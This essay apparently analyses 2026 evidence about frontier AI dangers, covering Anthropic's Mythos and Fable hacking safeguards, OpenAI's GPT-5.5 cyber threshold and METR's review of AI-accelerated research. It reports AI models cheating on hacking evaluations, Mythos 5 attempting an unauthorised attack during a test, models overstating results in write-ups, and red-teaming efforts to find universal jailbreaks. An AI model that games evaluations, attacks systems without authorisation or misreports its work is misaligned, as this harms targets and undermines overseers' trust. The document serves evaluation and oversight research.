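Keeping the system entirely inside Anthropic would have been safer against misuse, but it would have left the flaws in place for other systems to find. In the earlier example with invented figures, delay became the best option once the probability of danger exceeded about 12%. Restricted access had no protective benefit in that example, but here the partners could repair software that billions of people use. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

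The restriction could help only for a limited time. In July, AISI reported that two recent systems with published weights matched the hacking ability of leading closed systems released 4 to 7 months before them. At that pace, systems with published weights would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. They may have taken longer, since Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend. A joint British and American test in July found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese system, still trailed the best American ones.

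### Claiming a leap in finding flaws

Anthropic's claim needs to be split in two. For exploiting flaws, the evidence of a large advance was thin in April but became adequate in May, when Mythos Preview clearly outperformed other systems on the harder benchmarks. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so high scores need checking. On ExploitGym, for example, Mythos Preview captured the hidden text in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157 of them. The lower figure is the right measure of skill with a given flaw, though an attacker would accept any route that worked.

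It is not known whether the evidence is adequate to show a leap in finding flaws. Most of it shows that Mythos Preview finds many flaws, but showing a leap would require running Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on the same programs, with the same software and budget, and having reviewers judge the findings without knowing which system produced them. The Firefox figures come closest to such a comparison and suggest a substantial improvement. Epoch AI concludes more cautiously that Mythos Preview's advantage lay mainly in raising fewer false alarms and ranking flaws better by severity. That could still matter a great deal in practice, because people have to check every report.

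Later evidence from curl complicates the sceptical case. On November 5, according to daniel.haxx.se, an automated scanner from Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed flaws, one rated medium severity and the rest low. If reviewers accepted only a fifth of them, the same share as in the first report, curl would still have had nine previously unknown flaws. Some could be in code written since May, and a system newer than Mythos Preview may have found them. But many confirmed flaws would weaken Epoch AI's suggestion that earlier tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos Preview could.

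### Releasing Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone on June 9. It is the same underlying system as Claude Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview and went only to vetted users. As additional safeguards, separate AI systems screen Fable 5's conversations, and when they detect a request about hacking, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

Anthropic assumed that the hacking ability was dangerous and based its case on the safeguards, so this decision did not require a precise measurement of the ability. The safeguards stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. An outside partner got no harmful answers to single requests, even with 30 publicly known tricks. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests.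 They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

Testing for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak doesn't show that attackers would need a long time to find one. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is about one every 334 hours. Five people working full time would put in 334 hours in under two weeks. CSIS cites an assessment by the security company CrowdStrike that moderately resourced groups gain most from AI, and such groups could easily put in that much work. AISI's partial success also suggests that the most skilled testers work faster than the average.

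Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them require enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. The best test would measure how long its monitoring takes to detect a working jailbreak, but the launch announcement gives no such figure. The evidence was therefore adequate for expecting casual misuse to fail, but it was unknown whether it was adequate for expecting skilled and persistent attackers to fail. Anthropic had written 18 days before the launch that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for systems like this.

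Anthropic suspended access to both systems within days, after the US government applied export controls to them. It later restored access, and in October it reorganised access for security professionals, including to its most capable systems, into three levels. By then, its newer Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's hacking tests.

AISI found that Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack on a software project during a test. Anthropic had rated misaligned behaviour in the system as low at launch, but later acknowledged "increased uncertainty" after incidents in hacking evaluations. Safeguards that screen users' requests for misuse may not stop a system from doing harm that no user asked for.

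### OpenAI's decision about GPT-5.5

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in hacking but below Critical, so it needed both safeguards good enough for High and evidence that the model had not reached Critical.

To rule out Critical, OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a large computing budget and automatic checks on its progress, and had it look for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software and try to exploit them. It produced no working attack of critical severity on any of the programs in their standard configurations. This is much better evidence than a low benchmark score, because the task closely resembles OpenAI's first condition for Critical and GPT-5.5 had generous help.

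OpenAI's wording is still stronger than its evidence. It describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what GPT-5.5 can do, then states without qualification that the system lacks the Critical capability. A lower bound can support that conclusion only if the system fell well short of that capability. GPT-5.5 got through a simulated OpenAI network that locks out intruders who set off too many alarms, where its two predecessors had failed, but it failed another simulated network in all 16 attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved all of the firm's tests of single skills.

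The two companies' policies were more alike than their announcements suggest. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access: a version with safeguards for the public, a less restricted one for verified defenders, and the least restricted one for a small group doing specialised work. Anthropic adopted a similar arrangement in June, once it considered its safeguards ready.

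Benchmark scores available in April gave little reason to treat the two systems differently. The companies' tests on real software could have justified doing so, since Anthropic reported new attacks on major operating systems and browsers, while OpenAI's test produced none of critical severity. But each company used its own targets, tools and budget, so part of the difference may come from how thoroughly each one searched.

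OpenAI reached the same verdict on the next generation, GPT-5.6. It called the model "a meaningful step up" in hacking but kept it below Critical because it could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself, though it could find flaws and build parts of attacks. Its successor, Astra, did reach Critical. Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark that had set Mythos Preview apart in May was saturated within four months.

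## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and METR's reviews

An evaluator cannot watch an AI system speed up AI research the way she can watch it break into a test network, because the effect appears only in a company's progress over many months. In 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its systems had sped up its research enough to cross the threshold it had set, as those systems were becoming too capable for the tests it had relied on. METR reviewed Anthropic's reasoning twice and also took its own measurements of the company's progress.

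### The threshold and its 2026 revision

In Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the threshold covered systems that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier teams" doing research in fields where "fast progress could cause threats to international security" or "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". The report gave energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as examples. Anthropic used AI research as an early stand-in for the other fields because it understands AI research best.

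Anthropic feared that whoever controlled such fast research could upset the balance of power within or between countries. If the systems doing the research had dangerous goals of their own, people could lose control altogether. Faster AI research would also make every other risk from AI arrive sooner. The company had no agreed estimate of how likely these outcomes were, but it thought the stakes could be several times higher than for the other dangers in the report.

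"Dramatically accelerate" has no number attached. The version of the policy that took effect in July supplied one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the new definition as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

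This changed what an evaluator has to find out. A task test can help show whether a system can do a researcher's work, but to show that a company's progress has doubled, the evaluator also needs a record of progress over time, a baseline to compare it with, and an explanation of what caused the speedup.

The new threshold also works as an early warning, because a company could cross it while people still did the most important parts of the research, well before any catastrophe became likely. The words "expects" and "plausibly" suit an early warning because they mean Anthropic does not have to wait for the doubling to happen or prove what caused it.

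### The February case for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from automated research "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable system at the time, was far from being able to do all the work involved. Most of its evidence compared the system with an entry-level researcher, on the reasonable assumption that a system unable to do that job could not replace a top team.

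| Evidence | Result | Value for ruling the capability out |
|---|---|---|
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark | 21.24 of 45 solved on average | Some, though it tests programming and not research |
| First internal suite: improving machine-learning code and training small systems | At or near the maximum on most tasks | None |
| Second internal suite: scaled-down research projects | 0.613, above the rule-out line of 0.6 | None |
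| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought it could replace an entry-level researcher | The main support |
| Pace of progress across successive systems | Fairly steady for about a year, with low confidence | Weak |

The second suite's designer chose the 0.6 threshold by judgement. A score below it would have ruled out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The score of 0.613 meant that the suite could no longer rule out equivalence, though it did not prove it. The assessment therefore relied mostly on the survey.

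Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software. Staff said it could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself and lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities. Their estimates of how much it raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, which means a doubling of output. Anthropic said little about the median in its argument because it concentrated on whether the model could replace people.

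### METR's review in May

In May, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since Opus 4.6's release, including results from METR's own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

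METR criticized the survey for its small sample, poor framing and overly coarse answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Even if the 16 people were a random sample of staff, the formula for a run of failures would show only, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 17% of staff would have said yes. This limit applies to what staff believed, and colleagues who share information can all make the same mistake.

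The coarseness of the answers is a bigger problem. The survey could not distinguish sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance of a drop-in replacement from sixteen who each saw a 1% chance, because everyone in both groups would have answered no. If a missed danger is five times as bad as a false alarm, action is warranted above a 17% chance, so only the first group's beliefs would call for it.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. If the missing answer was to the replacement question, correcting the mistake raises the upper bound only from 17% to 18%. The mistake is still troubling because the argument relied so heavily on the survey and readers had no way to notice it.

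METR's most serious criticism was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The February threshold also covered dramatic acceleration, so evidence that AI could not replace any researcher was not enough to show that the threshold hadn't been reached.

METR updated its review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make to the public report. The updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR recommended a larger survey with more fine-grained answers, and asked for other evidence that would show progress earlier.

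The evidence that satisfied METR came from using the system after its release. It is close to a direct test, but it came too late to inform the original decision. Public reports are also poor evidence of how a developer uses its systems internally, where any acceleration of AI research would appear first.

### The August report and its private version

By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer showed improvements. Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2."

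METR also read a private version of this Risk Report. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

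Anthropic's reason for its wording was that it suspected its estimate was too high. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public statement gave readers no indication that the company was at the threshold, or that it thought it might already have crossed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's systems as of July 15 was low. METR also thought it "plausible" that Anthropic "had crossed their early warning threshold" by that month. In their October review of misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues had also accepted a conclusion while criticising the support for it.

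In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz also criticises the August process because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing Anthropic, had not used its power to request an outside review of the company's report. METR's review was part of a separate assessment that Anthropic had invited it to join.

### METR's own measurement

For that assessment, METR placed the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the public had previously learned about such matters mainly from the companies.

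The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast Anthropic's AECI scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew from March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimate | Ratio of recent growth to earlier growth |
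|---|---|
| Anthropic's systems, METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same question under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Systems from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made about two years' progress, at the earlier pace, in the year after October 2025.

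Where the data is split can change the answer greatly. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's calculations from the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview was the newest system. With the split at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the split at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3. The later split left only a short period of fast growth, so the jump to Mythos Preview dominated the result.

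The estimate also depends on which systems are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to about 1.9 when METR added recent systems that Anthropic used only internally. He says these systems make it untenable to claim that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and was otherwise unchanged, though someone looking only at public systems could reach that conclusion.

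Analysts must also choose the shape of the trend. When Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it compared seven shapes, including a single straight line, a line with one bend, separate lines for systems with and without reasoning training, and an exponential curve. A bend implies something changed at a particular time, whereas a smooth curve implies progress has been speeding up all along. Both can fit the same few points about equally well but give very different forecasts.

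### Reading 1.9 against a limit of 2

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so the measurement neither rules out a doubling nor establishes one. The interval can still be used to estimate how likely a doubling is. If 1.9 is the median and the uncertainty above it is shaped like half a bell curve, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2.

Under the rule for weighing errors, a 40% chance that the threshold had been crossed meant Anthropic should have treated it as crossed if it thought a missed warning was at least one and a half times as bad as a false one. A false warning would have meant extra work, such as more safeguards and fuller reports, but a missed one could leave the company unprepared for the danger it considers most likely to transform the world.

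The 40% covers only the random error in METR's preferred analysis. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 reflects the choice of method and, like an ensemble spread, doesn't give a probability. But it shows that an analyst who wanted a particular answer could probably find a defensible method that gives it. Anthropic should therefore have fixed the split date, the systems and the shape of the trend before it looked at the results.

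The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its systems to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. Each company's rate of progress on the public index roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024, when it began this training, and Anthropic's in late 2025. If AI assistance did not cause OpenAI's speedup, it may not have caused Anthropic's either.

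That would also help explain the ratio of 1.4. If OpenAI had already sped up before October 2025, including its systems would raise the earlier growth rate and lower the ratio. That possibility also matters for the threshold's second condition, because a doubling caused by a new training method would not count.

METR partly agrees, and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, though it is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. But METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the *current* acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR's reasons for this guess are in the material Anthropic removed, so readers cannot tell whether they answer nostalgebraist. The threshold's second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause, so METR's guess would meet it if readers could rely on that guess.

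"A factor of 2" can also refer to two different comparisons. In Cotra's summary, the July threshold compares present progress with past progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August statement as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's figures illustrate the difference. If the earlier rate was 1 and the present rate is 1.9, the first comparison gives a factor of 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 gain, progress without AI would run at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18, and the second comparison gives 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6.

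If progress reached 2.5 times the earlier rate, with the same share due to AI, the second comparison would give 2.5/1.3, or about 1.9. Anthropic could then truthfully say that AI had not yet doubled the company's rate of progress, even though that rate had more than doubled. A threshold needs to specify which comparison it uses, and the company's public statements need to use the same one.

### From benchmark scores to research speed

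The same growth in the index could come from researchers working faster, finding an unusually productive technique, or tuning systems more closely to the benchmarks. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link to wider ability is uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which can distort the index when accuracy matters most.

If AI assistance did cause the doubling, Cotra argues, researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of 2. In her simple model, overall capability is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Let *c* be the growth rate of compute and *s* the growth rate of efficiency, so that capability grows at *c* + *s*. To double this while compute grows as before, efficiency has to grow at

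2(*c* + *s*) − *c* = *c* + 2*s*,

which is 2 + *c*/*s* times its old rate. Cotra puts this at about 2.5 to 3, which corresponds to a *c*/*s* between 0.5 and 1. She widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration, and AI's part in it, are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms varies with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Allowing for that, Cotra arrives at a factor of roughly ten, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. She stresses that the figure is very uncertain.

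If nostalgebraist is right instead, researchers may hardly have sped up. A measurement of 1.9 is therefore compatible with researchers working barely faster than before or ten times faster. The index cannot show how much research sped up because it cannot show what caused the growth.

Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that if AI labour produced the doubling, a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet held research back, though it could later. If a better training method produced part of the doubling, AI progress was easier to make than he had thought. Either way, he expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did before, but he thinks a self-sustaining acceleration afterwards is far from inevitable.

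### Staff output, invention tests and developer trials

Other measurements avoid the index but have their own faults. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, and warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, combined the figure with standard economic models and concluded in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and concise as the old.

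Even if Kwa is right, doubling research labour would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.4 (the square root of 2) in Cotra's model. Greater personal output is therefore weak evidence that a company's overall progress has doubled.

Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, on a straightforward reading, AI would be worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including in meetings and while thinking, and calls this very unlikely. Many staff may have been thinking only of the tasks on which they used the system. In Cotra's initial range, doubling overall progress takes at least a fourfold labour gain, so anyone sceptical of the fourfold claim should also have doubted in the spring that AI alone had doubled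 Anthropic's progress.

Randomised trials can replace impressions with measured times, but their results date quickly. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of METR's work, reports that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer over their tasks. That result is good evidence against assuming that an impressive tool must save time, but it is almost no use as an estimate for late 2026, several generations of systems later. By February 2026, METR (2026) was presenting newer data on how AI speeds developers up, as part of an effort to improve its assessments of research acceleration.

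In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI systems could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer systems did better without fully solving the problem, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that AI can invent such methods.

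Epoch AI's result is consistent with METR's, because a system that cannot invent a leading method can still write code, run experiments and find bugs for a researcher capable of inventing one. Epoch AI tested only one problem, and other researchers might have got more out of the same systems. Still, the low scores support the view that the public systems of mid-2026 could not replace the best researchers, though the scores are little help in judging how much those systems speed researchers up.

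Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on November 20, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A developer cannot count on new tasks to give answers as clear as the old ones once did.

### Adequate for one purpose and not the other

Anthropic needed its evidence to support the claim that its current systems posed little catastrophic risk through automated research, and also to show whether they had reached a particular level of acceleration that they were close to. The first claim had a wide margin, so evidence could be adequate for it and still be too imprecise for the second purpose. Similarly, a river gauge accurate to half a metre can show that water three metres below the top of a flood wall is not about to spill over, but not whether the river has passed a warning mark ten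 centimetres above the present reading.

| Evidence | Bounding the risk from current systems | Warning that progress may have doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February report | Inadequate by itself, though the conclusion was right | Inadequate |
| Anthropic's August report | Adequate with the private data; unknown from the public version | Adequate in private, but the public statement gave no warning |
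| METR's assessment | Adequate for the systems it covered | Adequate to say "plausibly crossed", not "crossed" |

For the first purpose, it hardly matters whether the ratio is 1.5 or 2.8. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers described "signs of life". As long as that holds, fully automated research is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Epoch AI's test independently supports the same conclusion.

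For the second purpose, the uncertainty is as large as the distance that matters. Saturated task tests give no warning, however fast the systems improve. The index still moves, but a change in its trend shows only after several new systems, months after the acceleration began. A good early-warning measure would track the research itself, such as how quickly new ideas improve efficiency or how much of an important project a system completes without help.

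METR saw evidence of this sort that Anthropic withheld from readers. The removed material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern if speed is the danger. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Publishing it would therefore not have settled every dispute, but it would have let outsiders check the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, which is part of the basis for the verdict about the threshold.

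Anthropic also controlled the scope of the work. Midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between improving capabilities and researching safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. The check could have shown how much of the acceleration was going into safety research, though it would not have changed the estimate of 1.9.

Faster progress also makes METR's finding of low risk go out of date sooner. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, its systems would change twice as much in the three to six months between Risk Reports. METR's finding applies to the systems Anthropic had on July 15, and it should not carry over to later ones without new evidence that people still do the essential parts of the work.

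According to Cotra, Anthropic stated in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met the same month. By then, the faster progress that METR dates to October 2025 had lasted about a year. Some of the delay was unavoidable, since the numerical definition was only four months old and AI may not have been the main cause of the faster progress at first. But in August Anthropic already had an estimate just under 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, which was reason enough to warn then that it might soon meet the threshold.
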